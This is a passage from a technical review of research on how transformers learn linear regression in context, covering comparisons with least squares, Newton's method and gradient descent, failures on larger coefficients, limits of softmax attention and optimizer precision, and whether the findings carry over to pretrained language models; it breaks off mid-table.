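On prompts like those in training, complete transformers predict much as a good regression method would. In 20 dimensions, the errors of Garg and colleagues' 12-layer network were close to those of least squares, and its predictions changed with the query in a similar way. With 20 or more examples in the prompt, the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to the query pointed almost exactly along the true weight vector w. With fewer examples, many weight vectors fit the data, and least squares conventionally picks the shortest. This is the part of w that lies in the span of the example inputs, and the network's gradient pointed along it too.

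Mahankali and colleagues credit Akyürek and colleagues with finding that, when the labels are noisy, transformers with enough capacity learn the ideal predictor, ridge regression.

### Progress from layer to layer

Matching predictions don't show how the network computes them. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined the intermediate layers of a network with the same design and training as Garg's. They retrained the final readout separately for each layer, with all other weights frozen, to get one prediction per layer. The predictions improved with depth, and faster than gradient descent would.

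Their main comparison is iterative Newton, a second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. It estimates the inverse of the matrix S = Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ by repeating the update

M ← 2M − M S M

and uses the weight vector M Σ_i y_i x_i. In one dimension, MS is the fraction of the correct slope reached so far, and each update squares the fraction still missing. In the four-point context with y = 2x, S is 10 and Σ_i y_i x_i is 20. Starting from M = 0.02, the slope is 0.4, and the next five values are 0.72, 1.18, 1.66, 1.94 and 2.00. Gradient descent with the same first step removes a fifth of the remaining error each time, so it takes 32 steps to get as close.

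Fu and colleagues matched each layer with the iteration of Newton's method, and of gradient descent, whose errors were most similar. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations, and the last few layers essentially computed least squares. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

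A second version of the experiment used inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest. The directions were chosen at random for each prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could equalize the variances. The transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for equal variances, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to do as well.

Transformers can also express Newton's method. Fu and colleagues construct a transformer that performs k iterations in k + 8 layers, using ReLU attention without a causal mask. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two layers of linear attention are enough for one iteration.

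The trained network is probably not running Fu's construction, though, because it converges about three times as fast. Fu and colleagues claim only that it approximates some second-order method. The progress of BFGS, another such method, also tracked the network's progress across layers, and they cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent converges at a similar speed. A retrained readout also has the usual weakness of a probe. There is good evidence that the network converges faster than plain gradient descent, but much weaker evidence about which algorithm it uses.

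### Larger coefficients

Fu and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from the same distribution. Garg and colleagues also tested their network on some prompts from different distributions, and it performed fairly well. Its error hardly increased when they doubled the query or shrank it to a sixteenth of its size, and grew slowly outside that range.

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) tested larger shifts on a simpler task. They asked whether a model predicts every function in a class correctly at every query, given examples that determine the function. Least squares does this for linear functions.

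Their networks have 12 layers, 8 heads and 256 entries per token, with softmax attention, MLP layers and layer normalization. Each network trained on single-variable polynomials of one degree, from 1 to 6. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and no noise in the labels. The main test keeps the inputs in [−1, 1] but draws the coefficients from [−σ, σ]. The table gives the mean squared error for degree 1 (lines with an intercept).

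| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Kernel smoother | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Kernel ridge regression, Gaussian kernel | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.230 |
| Kernel ridge regression, polynomial kernel | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |

Least squares remains exact throughout. The errors of the kernel methods grow roughly a hundredfold between σ = 1 and σ = 10, as expected when labels and predictions both become ten times larger. The transformer's error grows by a factor of three million. As a fraction of the mean squared label, a scale on which always predicting zero would score 1, it rises from 0.00002 at σ = 1 to 0.37 at σ = 5 and 0.65 at σ = 10. The other degrees behave almost identically, with errors between 29 and 38 at σ = 10. *Towards Learning High-Precision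 Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also found a 12-layer transformer more brittle than gradient descent on unfamiliar regression targets.

Multiplying the coefficients by σ multiplies every label by σ and leaves the inputs unchanged. Least squares, ridge regression, Newton's method, gradient descent from zero and kernel smoothing would all then multiply their predictions by σ. The test therefore rules them all out as exact descriptions of the network at all scales.

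Naim and colleagues tested whether complete trained transformers behave like regression algorithms by multiplying the labels in a prompt by a factor α and comparing the average size of the predictions before and after. The predictions of least squares and kernel ridge regression grew by a factor of about α, while the transformer's grew much less.

Failure on larger inputs would be weaker evidence, because a network that ran gradient descent with a fixed learning rate could collapse on larger inputs, though not on larger labels. With η = 0.4, gradient descent solves the four-point example in one step. If the inputs double, each step multiplies the error in the slope by −3, and after 12 steps the error is more than 500,000 times its starting value.

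### Why the output has a limit

*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) had reported that predictions level off at fixed boundary values, about ±13.7 for a larger model and ±12 for a smaller one. It conjectured that the models memorize the largest and smallest values from training. Naim and colleagues also found boundary values for polynomials, and proved that final normalization always limits the predictions.

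Let h be the query token's final vector, with D entries. Before the learned gains and offset, layer normalization gives it a length of at most √D, or 16 for these networks. With gains g and offset b, the length is at most max|g| √D + |b|. A linear readout takes the dot product with a fixed vector u, so

|ŷ_q| ≤ |u| (max|g| √D + |b|)

apart from any constant that the readout adds. Everything on the right is fixed after training. The same argument covers RMSNorm and any continuous readout. Since every non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds any limit, no network of this kind can predict one correctly at all queries.

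The normalizations inside the blocks do not impose this limit on the output. Each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream but adds its result to the original, so the final vector is

h = (embedding of the query) + (sum of the block outputs)

The embedding contains a multiple of x_q, which can grow without limit.

The same sum implies another restriction, which Naim and colleagues do not discuss. Each block takes normalized vectors as input and its attention weights add up to one, so its output has a limit that depends only on the model's parameters. The labels can reach the query token only through these outputs. So even without final normalization, the examples can move the prediction at a given query only by a limited amount, however large the labels become. The prediction can still grow without bound as the query moves farther away, but its slope at very distant queries comes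 from the embedding and is the same for every prompt. These limits may be far above the values in the tests, so they do not by themselves explain an error at σ = 2.

The theorem also does not give the values at which predictions level off. In a degree-1 model with MLPs for its input and output maps, they leveled off at −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones. The training labels could range from −2 to 2, so in this model, at least, the limits were not those extremes.

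### Removing one part at a time

If final normalization only clipped a correct internal answer, removing it should reveal that answer. Deleting it from the trained network raised the error at σ = 1 to 434, but this is weak evidence against clipping because the readout had learned to work with normalized vectors. Naim and colleagues ran a better test by training a new network without final normalization. They also retrained with other parts removed or replaced.

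| Network, trained from scratch | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| No final normalization | 0.000004 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Final normalization with gains fixed at 2 | 0.000009 | 5.76 | 38.68 |
| Two attention layers, no MLP layers | below 0.005 | 6.26 | 39.17 |
| Softmax with flatter attention | 0.000007 | 4.81 | 30.41 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
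| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 4.57 | 32.93 |
| CosFormer | 0.000007 | 5.56 | 37.50 |
| MLPs and averaging, no attention or normalization | 0.00007 | 7.77 | 41.92 |

Sparsemax gives poorly matching tokens a weight of exactly zero, and CosFormer replaces the exponential with a cosine-based weighting. The last network encodes each example with an MLP, averages the encodings and passes the average and the query to a second MLP.

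Every version learned the task but failed outside the training range, with errors at σ = 10 between 27 and 42. So neither final normalization, the MLP layers nor softmax can be the only cause. The network in the last row failed even though it has none of the parts that Naim and colleagues blame, which suggests that much of the problem comes from training a flexible network on a narrow range, whatever its architecture.

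### Attention to fewer tokens

Naim and colleagues propose attention as a second bottleneck. If the best score among n tokens exceeds all the others by at least Δ, softmax gives that token a weight of at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−Δ))

With 40 examples and a query, the prompt has 81 tokens. The best token then gets at least 41% of the attention if the gap is 4, and at least 97% if it is 8.

They measure this concentration with the effective context size, 1/Σ_j a_j², where a_j is the attention weight of token j. It equals n for uniform attention over n tokens and 1 when a single token gets all the weight. Weights of two thirds and one third on two tokens give 1.8. In the first layer of the degree-1 network, the average over heads fell to about 1.8 when the queries came from a range nine times as wide as in training.

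They explain part of this with a single softmax layer without normalization, in which each number in the prompt is embedded as a multiple of one vector. The query's score with itself grows as x_q², while its scores with other tokens grow only as x_q. As the query grows, a head with a positive score scale therefore comes to attend to the query itself, and a head with a negative one to the smallest or largest number in the prompt. The rate at which the output changes with the query then depends on the weights and the prompt's length, whereas a regression method would take that rate from the examples.

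This plausibly explains what happens at distant queries, but not the failure on larger coefficients. Naim and colleagues measured the concentration with shifted queries and familiar examples, whereas the coefficient test keeps the queries in their training range. Flattening the attention did not reduce the error in that test either. At σ = 10, dividing the trained network's attention scores by 2 left the error at about 30, and making attention nearly uniform raised it to 41. Linear attention, which has no softmax to saturate, failed in the same way.

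### What the collapse rules out

Naim and colleagues argue that a network running a regression algorithm would not collapse so abruptly. That holds for an algorithm that works at every scale, but a range-limited one can collapse just as fast. Suppose a rule runs least squares exactly and then clips both coefficients to the training range [−1, 1]. It would be perfect at σ = 1, and its errors at larger σ follow from the uniform distribution:

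| Rule | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with clipped coefficients | 0.22 | 1.19 | 5.69 | 32.40 |
| Trained transformer | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |

The transformer does somewhat better than the clipped rule at every scale. Clipping also makes sense given the training data, because a Bayesian who knew that coefficients never exceed 1 and allowed for a little label noise would do something very similar. A steep rise in error therefore doesn't rule out near-exact regression inside the training range, though these results don't show that the network clips coefficients.

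The point at which the error rises also depends on the training range. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (*SSA*, 2025) trained a similar 12-layer network on coefficients and inputs from a standard normal distribution, which occasionally produces values of 3 or more. Its error was only 0.0003 when the standard deviation of the coefficients doubled and 0.006 when it tripled, compared with 0.04 and 0.62 for the network trained on [−1, 1].

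Widening the uniform range has a similar effect, but with the same network and training budget, it seems to trade precision for range. A network trained on inputs and coefficients from [−5, 5] had an error of 0.03 at σ = 5, compared with 4.29 for the original. At σ = 1, however, its error was 0.01, about a thousand times the original's. Training on [−100, 100] failed altogether, with errors above 2,000 even on small coefficients.

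However, a network trained on inputs between 0 and 1 was accurate there but failed on inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude. This is harder to reconcile with regression plus a limit on magnitude. It fits a network that approximates the regression formula only in the region its training data covered.

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) reach a similar conclusion in 20 dimensions. They trained GPT-2-style networks on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace, then tested them on inputs from the other ten directions and from the full space. Least squares handles all three kinds of input, but the transformers worked only in the training subspace. Restricting the weight vectors instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Even on prompts like those in training, the transformers' error levelled off orders of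 magnitude above that of least squares.

These tests are severe. No training input had a component in the missing directions, so training never adjusted the network's weights for those components, and the later layers would receive nearly arbitrary numbers whatever algorithm they run. With restricted weight vectors, the best predictor for the training tasks assumes that w has no component outside the subspace, so a network that had learned its task perfectly would fail on the new ones. The results refute the claim in the title's sense, since least squares makes no such assumption, but they don't rule out a regression method adapted to the training tasks.

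Hill and colleagues also compared the network's internal vectors just before the readout. For familiar prompts, these vectors varied mainly along the same two directions, while unfamiliar prompts produced less stable patterns. A score based on this difference correlated strongly with low loss, so it might help detect prompts on which the network will fail.

A more informative experiment would repeat Fu's layer-by-layer comparison at σ = 2 or 3. If the middle layers still matched Newton's method and only the last ones diverged from it, the network would contain a fairly general algorithm with a limited output. If the first layers already diverged, the algorithm itself would be limited. The label-scaling test on the network without final normalization favours the second possibility, but it measures only the final prediction.

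### Partial remedies

Naim, Bhar and colleagues blame softmax for at least part of the failure and replace its exponential. Their function, Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA), turns a score z into

(1 + b|z|)^n if z ≥ 0, and (1 + b|z|)^(−n) if z < 0

and then divides by the sum over tokens, as softmax does. Training sets b and n. Positive scores now raise a token's weight polynomially, so attention concentrates more slowly. For two tokens with scores 2 and 1, softmax gives the first 73% of the attention. If both scores become ten times larger, it gets more than 99.99%. With b = 1 and n = 2, SSA gives the first token 69% and then 78%, and its share never exceeds 80% however large the scores become.

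In their experiments on linear functions, SSA substantially reduced the error on larger coefficients and beat every other scoring function they tried. They report that it still performs poorly when inputs and functions both move far from the training distribution. The improvement is evidence that the scoring function affects how far a network generalizes, but it does not show that softmax is the root cause, given how the networks with linear attention and without attention behaved.

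Another repair is to divide the labels in each prompt by their typical size and multiply the prediction by the same number, which forces predictions to scale with the labels. Naim and colleagues found that this helped far outside the training range but raised the error at σ = 1 from 0.000009 to 0.10. With exact rescaling, an error of 0.10 at σ = 1 implies about 10 at σ = 10, which is better than 27 but still poor.

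More varied training inputs can help with shifts in the inputs, at least for the larger nonlinear transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained.

In the most effective fix that Naim and colleagues tested, a 12-layer transformer receives only the inputs and turns each into 16 features. An exact ridge regression, rather than the transformer, then fits the labels to these features and a constant. The error rises only from 0.0007 at σ = 1 to 0.08 at σ = 10, about the hundredfold growth expected of a method that is linear in the labels. But the designer has to know in advance that ridge regression suits the task, whereas the appeal of in-context learning is that the network learns from the examples how to predict.

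## Why might training miss an algorithm that the architecture can express?

Researchers have hand-built transformers that run gradient descent or Newton's method, which work for coefficients of any size. The trained transformers in the previous section failed on coefficients only a few times larger than those in training. Such a gap can have three causes. The standard architecture may be unable to run the algorithm exactly, because most constructions replace or omit parts of that architecture. A different algorithm may have a lower training loss. Or the optimizer may stop before it reaches the weights with the lowest loss.

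Comparing losses helps to separate these causes. One can set the weights by hand so that the network runs the algorithm, then measure its loss on the training distribution. If this loss is lower than the trained network's, the optimizer missed a better solution. If it is the same or higher, minimizing the loss does not favor the algorithm over what the network learned. If no setting of the weights runs the algorithm accurately, the cause is the architecture.

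A single softmax head trained on linear regression ends up closer to a smoother than it has to be because of the loss. Sometimes training misses an algorithm because a better one has lower loss. For example, linear attention could run plain gradient descent on correlated inputs, but it learns preconditioned gradient descent.

The loss also doesn't depend on prompts that never occur in training. Two networks that agree on all the training prompts therefore have the same loss, even if only one of them runs least squares on other prompts. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the failure of regression-trained transformers on shifted prompts as consistent with memorization, but a regression rule that works only within the training range would fail in the same way.

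### Can softmax attention square a number?

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how much of the problem comes from the architecture and how much from the optimizer. They broke gradient descent into three operations: copying entries between tokens, applying a fixed linear map, and multiplying two entries. Computing the gradient, Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_i, requires multiplication because w, x_i and y_i all change from prompt to prompt.

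One layer of softmax attention with a single head and a causal mask provably cannot square every entry of its input exactly. Since squaring is a special case of multiplication, the layer can't multiply exactly either.

The proof considers prompts in which only one entry is nonzero, the number u in the token at position a. Every other token must output zero. The tokens before position a attend only to one another, so this forces their values to be zero. The token at position a gives itself the score Au² and every earlier token the score 0, where A depends on the query and key matrices. Its output is therefore

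p(u) (Vu + B), with p(u) = exp(Au²) / (exp(Au²) + a − 1)

where V and B are fixed numbers from the value matrix and its offset. This output has to equal u² for every u. Both p(u) and u² are the same for u and −u, so the term Vu must vanish, which means V = 0. At u = 0 the output must be zero, so B = 0 as well. But then the output is zero for every u, which is a contradiction.

The theorem covers one head without an MLP layer and rules out only exact equality. Two heads can already come close. As Huben and Morris showed, a softmax head can compute SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). Adding two such heads with opposite signs gives

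(2/ε²) (SiLU(εu) + SiLU(−εu)) ≈ u² − ε²u⁴/12

With ε = 0.1, the pair returns 0.9992 for u = 1 and 8.93 for u = 3. A smaller ε reduces the approximation error but increases rounding error, because the result is then a tiny difference between larger numbers, multiplied by a very large weight. With 32-bit numbers, the smallest achievable error at u = 1 is, by a rough estimate, near 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰ when squared.

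One objection to the theorem is that the architecture should never be the obstacle, because universal approximation theorems say a large enough transformer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. Liu and colleagues reply that these theorems typically require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. That reply overstates the difficulty of squaring alone, since two heads get close. But a very accurate approximation can still require a large MLP layer. The MLP layers in their transformers use ReLU, so a single layer approximates u² with straight pieces. The squared error falls with the fourth power of the number of pieces, so lowering it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴ takes 100 times as many pieces.

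The difficulty also depends on the type of MLP layer. Gated layers already multiply two functions of the token. If one of these functions passes through a SiLU, two hidden units with opposite signs give the exact product, because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z. Ignoring normalization, a transformer with gated layers can therefore express the operation that Liu and colleagues identify as the bottleneck.

### How precise are trained transformers?

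Liu and colleagues trained transformers separately on copying, linear maps and multiplication, using prompts of 40 tokens with 20 entries each. Two layers were enough to learn copying and linear maps with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸. The multiplication task required the network to multiply the first ten entries of each token by the last ten, and the error was still around 10⁻⁶ with eight layers. In two-layer networks, adding heads or widening the attention or MLP layers helped little.

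At least part of the error in short training runs comes from the optimizer rather than the architecture. Training a one-layer transformer for 1,000 times as many steps reduced its multiplication error by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The error of a network that can multiply exactly fell by a similar factor.

The main experiment compared transformers with gradient descent on linear regression with 20 noiseless examples in five dimensions. Machine precision, the accuracy of the computer's arithmetic, limits how accurate both can be. For 32-bit numbers near one, it is about 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴.

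At first, extra layers lowered the transformers' error faster than the same number of gradient steps would, much as Fu and colleagues had found. The gains then faded, and networks with 32 and 64 layers had nearly the same error. The best transformer's error was about 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent kept improving until its error was close to machine precision, almost a million times lower.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the transformers do not learn a standard numerical algorithm. The plateau alone is weak evidence for this, because a network running such an algorithm with inaccurate arithmetic could also plateau. For example, if each layer halves the remaining error but adds an error of 0.0001, the total error levels off at 0.0002 as layers are added, which is a squared error of 4 × 10⁻⁸.

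Changing the scale of the targets is a better test. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on inputs for which gradient descent with one fixed step size always converges. They then made the weight vectors, and so the labels, ten times larger. The transformer's mean squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸. If its predictions had scaled with the labels, the error would have grown by a factor of 100.

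Most statistical tasks do not need errors as small as 10⁻¹⁴. If the labels have noise of variance 0.1, reducing the avoidable error from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴ makes no noticeable difference to the predictions. Liu and colleagues accept that numerical and statistical accuracy are separate goals, and they are interested in scientific computing, where small errors can grow over a long simulation. High precision also helps to identify the algorithm, because methods with almost the same loss on noisy labels can have losses that differ by many orders of magnitude on noiseless ones. The scaling result matters for statistical tasks too, because an error of 10⁻⁸ is no longer negligible once it has grown by a factor of 10⁸.

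### When the optimizer is the obstacle

To rule out the architecture as the cause, Liu and colleagues used two networks that multiply exactly, linear attention and BaseConv. BaseConv is a gated convolution in which each layer multiplies a linear function of each token, entry by entry, by a weighted sum over other tokens. With hand-set weights, a 100-layer BaseConv network ran gradient descent and reached an error of about 10⁻¹³, so rounding errors did not build up.

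Training did not find these weights. When a standard transformer with BaseConv in place of softmax attention was trained on the full regression task, its error stalled near 10⁻⁵. The largest of these models were 100 times worse than transformers of the same size. They still had normalization and MLP layers, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the optimizer.

They therefore removed those parts and gave three-layer networks a simpler task. The prompt contained the examples and a current estimate w, and the network had to return the gradient at w. Training with Adam still stalled under both constant and decaying learning rates, even though neither the gradients nor the learning rate had reached zero. A slower decay gave better results but took far more steps.

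They traced the stall to noise in the gradient. Each training step uses a random batch of problems, so its gradient is the true gradient g plus a random error. Liu and colleagues measured the noise by drawing several batches at the same weights and computing the average cosine similarity between their gradients. If the errors are independent and have mean squared length v, this similarity is roughly

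|g|² / (|g|² + v)

The cosine similarity between gradients from different batches is close to 1 when the gradients point in nearly the same direction. When the noise in each gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient, the similarity is about 0.01, and the optimizer moves almost at random. In the experiments, low similarity predicted the stall in training.

Two changes to the training procedure addressed this problem. The first lowered the learning rate when the similarity between batches was high and raised it when the similarity was low, so that the weights could leave the region where they were stuck. The second averaged Adam's updates over time, which reduced the final error by a factor of up to 100,000. With both changes, BaseConv and linear attention learned to compute the gradient with an error of about 10⁻¹³.

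Liu and colleagues then used the trained networks inside ordinary gradient descent. An outer program fed the current estimate to the network, subtracted a multiple of the returned gradient, and repeated this until the estimate stopped changing. The final error was between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹², about 100,000 times lower than that of the best transformer trained on the whole task.

This required a great deal of supervision. The training target was the gradient itself, and the outer program supplied the step size and the repetition, so the network did not discover gradient descent. Networks trained to carry out several steps in one pass had an error of about 10⁻¹¹ for two or three steps and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for four. Beyond four steps, training became unstable. Layer normalization made deeper networks trainable but raised the error at least a thousandfold on the tasks with few steps. None of the networks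 learned the full regression task end to end to high precision.

Restoring MLP layers and normalization also raised the error on the single-gradient task, by a factor of up to a million. An added MLP layer can't reduce what a network can express, because training could set its weights to zero, so any harm it does must come from training. Normalization, however, might limit what the network can express. Part of the difference in error may come from the learning rate schedule, which had to be gentler for the network with MLP layers because its training was unstable.

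Near-perfect training still did not guarantee a general algorithm. On larger regression targets, the iterated BaseConv model lost 10,000 times less accuracy than the transformer. But the iterated linear attention model did about as badly as the transformer, and its estimates diverged once the targets were more than four times as large as in training. Since the optimization had succeeded, the likely cause is that the training loss contained almost no information about larger targets. The two iterated models may differ because of the polynomials they can form. Three layers of linear attention can produce terms of degree up to 27, compared with 8 for three layers of BaseConv, while the exact gradient has degree 3. Unneeded terms that are tiny on the training data could grow very fast on larger targets.

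Liu and colleagues also tested models on simple differential equations, which reduce to least-squares problems. Transformers with 4 to 24 layers all had errors near 10⁻⁴. A BaseConv network trained on explicit gradients and then applied repeatedly had an error of about 10⁻¹⁰.

### Multi-step algorithms that training can reach

For some simplified networks, theorists have proved that training does reach a multi-step algorithm. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, studied one linear attention layer applied L times with the same weights. Training minimizes the error in the query's predicted label after the last loop, with no targets for the earlier loops.

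One proof shows that the weights with the lowest loss implement L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. The loss is not convex, but whenever it is well above its minimum, the gradient is large enough to keep lowering it, so gradient flow gets close to the best weights. The proof fixes most of the weights at zero and assumes uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and unlimited training prompts.

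The required prompt length is extreme. For n examples in d dimensions, the theorem on the best weights needs

n ≥ 64 L² d⁴ 16^L

With five dimensions and four loops, this comes to about 42 billion examples. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that a looped linear network can run gradient descent efficiently without such long prompts if the examples are well-conditioned, meaning they cover all input directions fairly evenly. Its error bound shrinks as exp(−T/(2κ)), where T is the number of loops and κ, the condition number, measures how uneven the coverage is. For κ = 5, the bound falls to 1% after 46 loops. The bound assumes that the network already has the right weights.

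Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) improved the training result in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*. They point out that Gatmiry's guaranteed loss is worse than what a single gradient step achieves. In their sharper analysis, prompt length needs to grow only slightly faster than d, and about log d loops are enough to make the loss very small.

Their main result concerns chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results and reads them back before answering. Their model has one linear attention layer and must return the weight vector of a noiseless regression problem. If it must answer immediately, it can do no better than one gradient step with learning rate n/(n + d + 1). With ten dimensions and 20 examples, this leaves a loss of 1.77, compared with 5 for always answering zero. With chain of thought, the model appends its current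 estimate to the prompt as a new token, and the same layer takes the next step from that estimate.

Huang, Wang and Lee proved that gradient flow finds weights that do this. In the first stage of training, the weights for each input direction move towards their targets almost independently of the others. But small errors in many directions can add up to a large one, so they also proved that the remaining errors shrink together.

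The model trains on correct intermediate estimates but works from its own in use, so its errors could accumulate. A proof shows that these errors stay under control, even for inputs with a different covariance, as long as gradient descent with the learned step size would converge on them. In experiments with random starting weights, the trained matrices had the predicted form. The loss was far below 1.77 with ten intermediate steps and kept falling as the number of steps increased to 40.

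As in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the training data contained the steps of gradient descent. The target for each new token was the next gradient descent estimate, except for the last target, which was the true weight vector. The proof shows that the optimizer can learn the algorithm when the loss supervises each step.

The results suggest that how fast softmax attention trains depends on how sharp the attention has to become. In Zhang and Cao's classification task, where the best scores are finite, training converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

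In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a teacher that averages a fixed set of tokens for each output position and applies a fixed matrix to the average, as a convolution with average pooling does. A softmax layer can copy this teacher exactly only if it gives every other token zero weight, which would require infinite attention scores. Gradient descent from zero initialization recovers both the teacher's matrix and its choice of tokens, but the excess loss falls only in proportion to 1/T after T steps. A matching lower bound shows that it cannot fall faster in this setting. Reducing the excess loss from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴ therefore takes a million times as many steps.

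The teacher is the same for every input, so the layer learns a fixed function rather than an in-context algorithm. Training can also leave part of the teacher unlearned. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, the layer failed to copy the teacher's attention pattern for patches at the edge of the image, which are almost always blank and so hardly affect the loss.

All four training results are for models that merge the query and key matrices, train on Gaussian inputs and omit MLP layers and normalization. The results differ in which network is trained and in how much of the algorithm the training target contains.

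| Result | Network | Training target | Other simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatmiry and colleagues | linear attention layer, looped | the query's label after the last loop | most weights fixed at zero |
| Huang, Wang and Lee, chain of thought | linear attention layer that reads its own outputs | every gradient descent estimate, then the true weight vector | special starting weights |
| Zhang and Cao | softmax layer, looped after training | one gradient descent step | weights start at zero |
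| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | softmax layer | the output of a fixed teacher | attention depends only on token positions |

Only the looped linear network learns to take several gradient steps when trained on the final prediction alone. Garg and colleagues trained their regression transformers on this kind of target.

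## How much of this carries over to pretrained language models?

Garg and colleagues trained their transformers only on regression prompts. A language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, which rarely consists of labelled examples followed by a query, so its in-context learning is a by-product. Its examples are also harder to parse. A regression input was a single vector, but a film review takes up dozens of tokens, and the model must infer from the text which part is the input and which is the label. Softmax attention, MLP layers and normalization also act together across dozens of layers. Naim and colleagues retrained small networks without one of these components, but doing the same with a language model is expensive.

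### Constructed weights and real ones

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the constructions are poor evidence about such models. Their main objection is that the networks in the supporting experiments trained only on the family of tasks used to test them. They also object to the weights:

- The linear construction contains the factor η/N, which changes with the number of examples and is undefined for a prompt without any.
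- At the width of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero. The real matrices are far less sparse.
- GPT-J, an older open model, kept its in-context accuracy between training steps 310,000 and 380,000 while its weights kept changing.

The objection about training is the most serious. A softmax head normalizes its attention weights to sum to one, so it needs no separate factor that depends on N. Rotating the residual stream makes the sparse matrices dense without changing the linear network's predictions. Many settings of the weights can implement the same predictor, as Mahankali and colleagues noted for a single layer.

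### Prompting against fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent on LLaMA-7B. They used four text classification datasets, including news topics (AGNews) and film-review sentiment (SST-2). The model either received one to eight labelled examples in its prompt, or trained on the same examples for 200 passes and then saw the test input alone. Prompting was usually more accurate and improved faster with more examples. Fine-tuning needed far more data to reach comparable accuracy:

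| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model recognizes the task and uses what it has already learned about it. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) likewise notes that prompting often outperforms fine-tuning, and tries to make gradient descent behave more like prompting.

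The ten most probable next tokens of the prompted and fine-tuned models also overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. But fine-tuning runs with different learning rates and durations mostly overlapped little with one another too, so low overlap doesn't show that prompting uses a different kind of algorithm. Updating only the value matrix of one middle or late layer left a similar gap between the prompted and fine-tuned models. Shen and colleagues could not search every subset of the weights, so they have not ruled out gradient descent on some smaller model inside the network.

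### The order of the examples

Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Order does affect the output of language models. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning, even with optimizers that process examples in small batches. Qwen-7B and GPT-J behaved similarly.

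Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that the result of gradient descent depends on the order of the examples if it processes them one at a time. For instance, with a starting slope of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, one step on (1, 1) followed by one on (1, 3) gives a slope of 1.75, while the reverse order gives 1.25.

Shen's comparison with small batches only partly answers this. The fine-tuned models became less sensitive to order during training, but Shen and colleagues checked them only every 20 training passes, and a single forward pass has room for far fewer steps. The causal mask also makes multi-step constructions depend on order, because the unfitted part of an early example's label can reflect only the examples before it. Order sensitivity therefore rules out full-batch gradient descent, least squares and kernel smoothing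 as exact descriptions, but not sequential or masked versions of them.

### Similarity scores and layer causality

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023) reported that prompting and fine-tuning change a language model's internal vectors in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same kind of model, with 1.3 billion weights. At each layer, they recorded the attention output for the test input alone, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning. Their score is the cosine similarity between the change from adding examples and the change from fine-tuning, averaged over layers.

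The original study rescaled the vectors to length one before subtracting, which inflates the similarity score. Suppose two unrelated random changes each double a vector's length. Rescaling shrinks the original vector's contribution by the same amount in both cases, so the two differences share a component and their similarity is 0.25 instead of 0.

Without the rescaling, models with random weights did about as well as the pretrained one. These are averages over five datasets:

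| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
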